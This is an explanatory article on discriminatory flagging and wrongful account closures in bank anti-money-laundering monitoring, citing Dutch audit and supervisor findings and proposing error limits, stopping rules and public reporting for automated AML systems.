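The paper gives international students as an example of people whom a monitoring system may flag without any sign of crime. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international AML standards, publishes lists of warning signs, and a common combination is a new account and a non-domestic customer. International students often match both and also receive transfers from abroad. The researchers did not test this example, but it closely fits Linh's situation.

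If the bank changed Linh's country in its records but left the three payments from her family, her score might stay the same. The test would then attribute the alert to her behaviour, which may count as an acceptable reason. But many foreign students pay their fees with money from relatives abroad, and the test does not establish whether such payments predict laundering among students or only show that their families live elsewhere. The bank has to check that separately.

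### What Dutch investigators found

The Netherlands has examined discrimination in bank AML checks in unusual detail. Its national audit office, the Algemene Rekenkamer, studied 217 reports that banks had filed about suspected money laundering, and 61.8% concerned someone with a foreign-sounding surname. The full Dutch report, *Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend* (2026), says this is disproportionate to the number of people with a migration background. Many of the names came from the Middle East and Eastern Europe.

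With 217 reports, the margin of error is about 6.5 points either way. It is less clear whether the figure reveals discrimination, and the auditors did not claim to have proved it. They suggested that migrant workers may more often be victims of labour exploitation, and that transactions with countries on risk lists come up more often, but they could not establish that these factors explained the whole difference. They also did not audit the banks themselves. The figure counts reports, not mistakes, so it does not show how many of these people were innocent.

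The auditors also interviewed umbrella organisations for mosques and churches. Mosques still faced frequent questions about their payments, including domestic payments that involved no cash, while Catholic and Protestant churches were mostly questioned when their boards changed. Of 149 hospitality businesses, 70% reported no checks, although the sector is high-risk because it handles a lot of cash. If banks based their checks on risk alone, hospitality businesses would probably face more of them.

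The Netherlands Court of Audit (2026) accepts that treating groups differently may be justifiable if the approach demonstrably works and is based on risk. It concludes that nobody can say the difference is justified, because nobody has adequate evidence that the approach works. This puts the burden of proof on the bank and its supervisor. I think that is right, because a customer such as a mosque cannot find out how many launderers the bank has caught.

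Customers' own reports are consistent with this. Hollander and van Werkhooven (2025), in *Ervaren discriminatie bij dienstverlening door banken en betaalinstellingen*, surveyed people for the finance ministry. Of about 2,500 who had dealt with a bank or payment firm in the previous two years, 4.9% said they had experienced discrimination, down from 6.5% a year earlier. The share was 9% among people with a non-European migration background and 4% among those with no migration background. The survey measured reported experience rather than proven discrimination, and it covered much more than AML, including refused mortgages and complaints about age.

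Banks' own records had suggested a much smaller problem. In a 2024 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the finance minister described a self-assessment in which banks saw little or no structural discrimination and had recorded hardly any complaints. The banking association NVB (2024) reported that every bank in the same exercise thought it might be missing some signals. By 2026, all the firms in a study by the conduct supervisor AFM acknowledged that customers experienced discrimination (*Tegengaan van discriminatie door banken*, 2026).

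DutchNews.nl's *ING carried out extra checks on clients with foreign names* (2024) reports that in July 2024 the Dutch human-rights monitor found that ING had discriminated against two customers, one of whom had tried to send €100 to somebody with an Arabic name. Both cases arose from screening for people under sanctions, according to privacy-web.nl. The rulings should not be read as findings about laundering checks, because matching names to a list is a different task from monitoring payments and produces a different kind of error.

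### What testers and supervisors can demand

An independent tester should get the full list of closures and draw her own sample from it. The list has to include closures that the bank describes as commercial, because otherwise the bank could lower its measured error rate by relabelling doubtful ones. She should also see where the model's training labels came from, and the results of any tests that changed a customer's country to see whether the output changed. A tester who looks only for missed launderers will not find wrongful closures such as Linh's.

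Supervisors have so far asked mainly about procedures. In 2024 DNB, the Dutch central bank, surveyed 25 banks serving 98% of retail and small-business customers about their measures against discrimination, and found that some banks' measures were much more specific than others'. In its 2025 follow-up, DNB praised the firms' risk analyses and noted that many had changed work instructions and put particular directors in charge. These are sensible steps, but a supervisor also needs to know whether fewer innocent customers now lose their accounts.

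### When to stop an automated step

A bank should set its error limits before it sees the results, because a manager who has just paid for a system will be tempted to accept any error rate. It also has to decide what to do when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose the bank in the audit had set a limit of 5% wrong closures. The audit's interval of 3.7% to 8.3% includes that limit, so the bank cannot tell from the audit whether it exceeded it.

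For closures and full freezes, the bank should stop unless the whole interval lies below the limit, because waiting for better data harms the customer. The bank in the example would therefore have to stop. For a hold of a few hours, it could reasonably continue while the reviewer draws a larger sample.

Checking too often can stop a sound system by chance. If the true error rate is exactly at the limit and each check has a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding it too high, 52 independent weekly checks have a 73% chance of at least one false alarm. Four quarterly checks have about a 10% chance. The bank can combine a quarterly audit with a few triggers that need no statistics:

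- a fault that affects every similar case, such as a broken data feed
- more frozen accounts than analysts can review before the deadline
- a new version of the model that nobody has tested on the bank's own cases
- a large difference between customer groups that the bank cannot explain

When a bank stops an automated step, it should return to the last safe procedure and keep monitoring. Software that closes accounts wrongly can still raise alerts for analysts to investigate. If the software clears launderers by mistake, the bank should have people review the alerts instead and re-examine those cleared since the last test the software passed. Before the bank automates the step again, the error rate in a fresh sample should be within the limit.

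### What to publish

Outsiders cannot currently compare AML systems. Nahimana and Gaba note that researchers often report improvements on private data, and that confidentiality rules restrict access to the outcomes of suspicious activity reports (SARs). A bank can still publish totals without revealing any SAR or threshold.

The most useful figures for each type of restriction would be how many customers were affected, how many waited longer than a day, a week and a month, and how many appealed and won. The bank should add the size and result of its latest audit, its definition of a wrong decision, and a breakdown by customer group wherever the numbers are large enough that no individual could be identified. It should also publish how many alerts its software cleared and how many errors it found in a sample of those alerts.

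The figures need a common format. Two banks may each reverse 30% of appealed closures, but if one receives 60 appeals per 1,000 closures and the other six, the second has corrected a tenth as many mistakes per closure. A bank that serves many migrants may also restrict more customers than one that serves mostly civil servants, even if it treats each individual more carefully.

In November 2024 the Dutch finance ministry listed a planned procedure for closing and blocking accounts that would clarify the extent and causes of blocks (Ministerie van Financiën, 2024). According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), a working group of banks, supervisors and investigators is looking for better ways to measure the results of AML work, and the minister promised a progress letter in the autumn.

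A bank could still improve most of these figures by refusing applications from students like Linh, since people who never become customers can't lose their accounts. The published data should therefore include refused applications.
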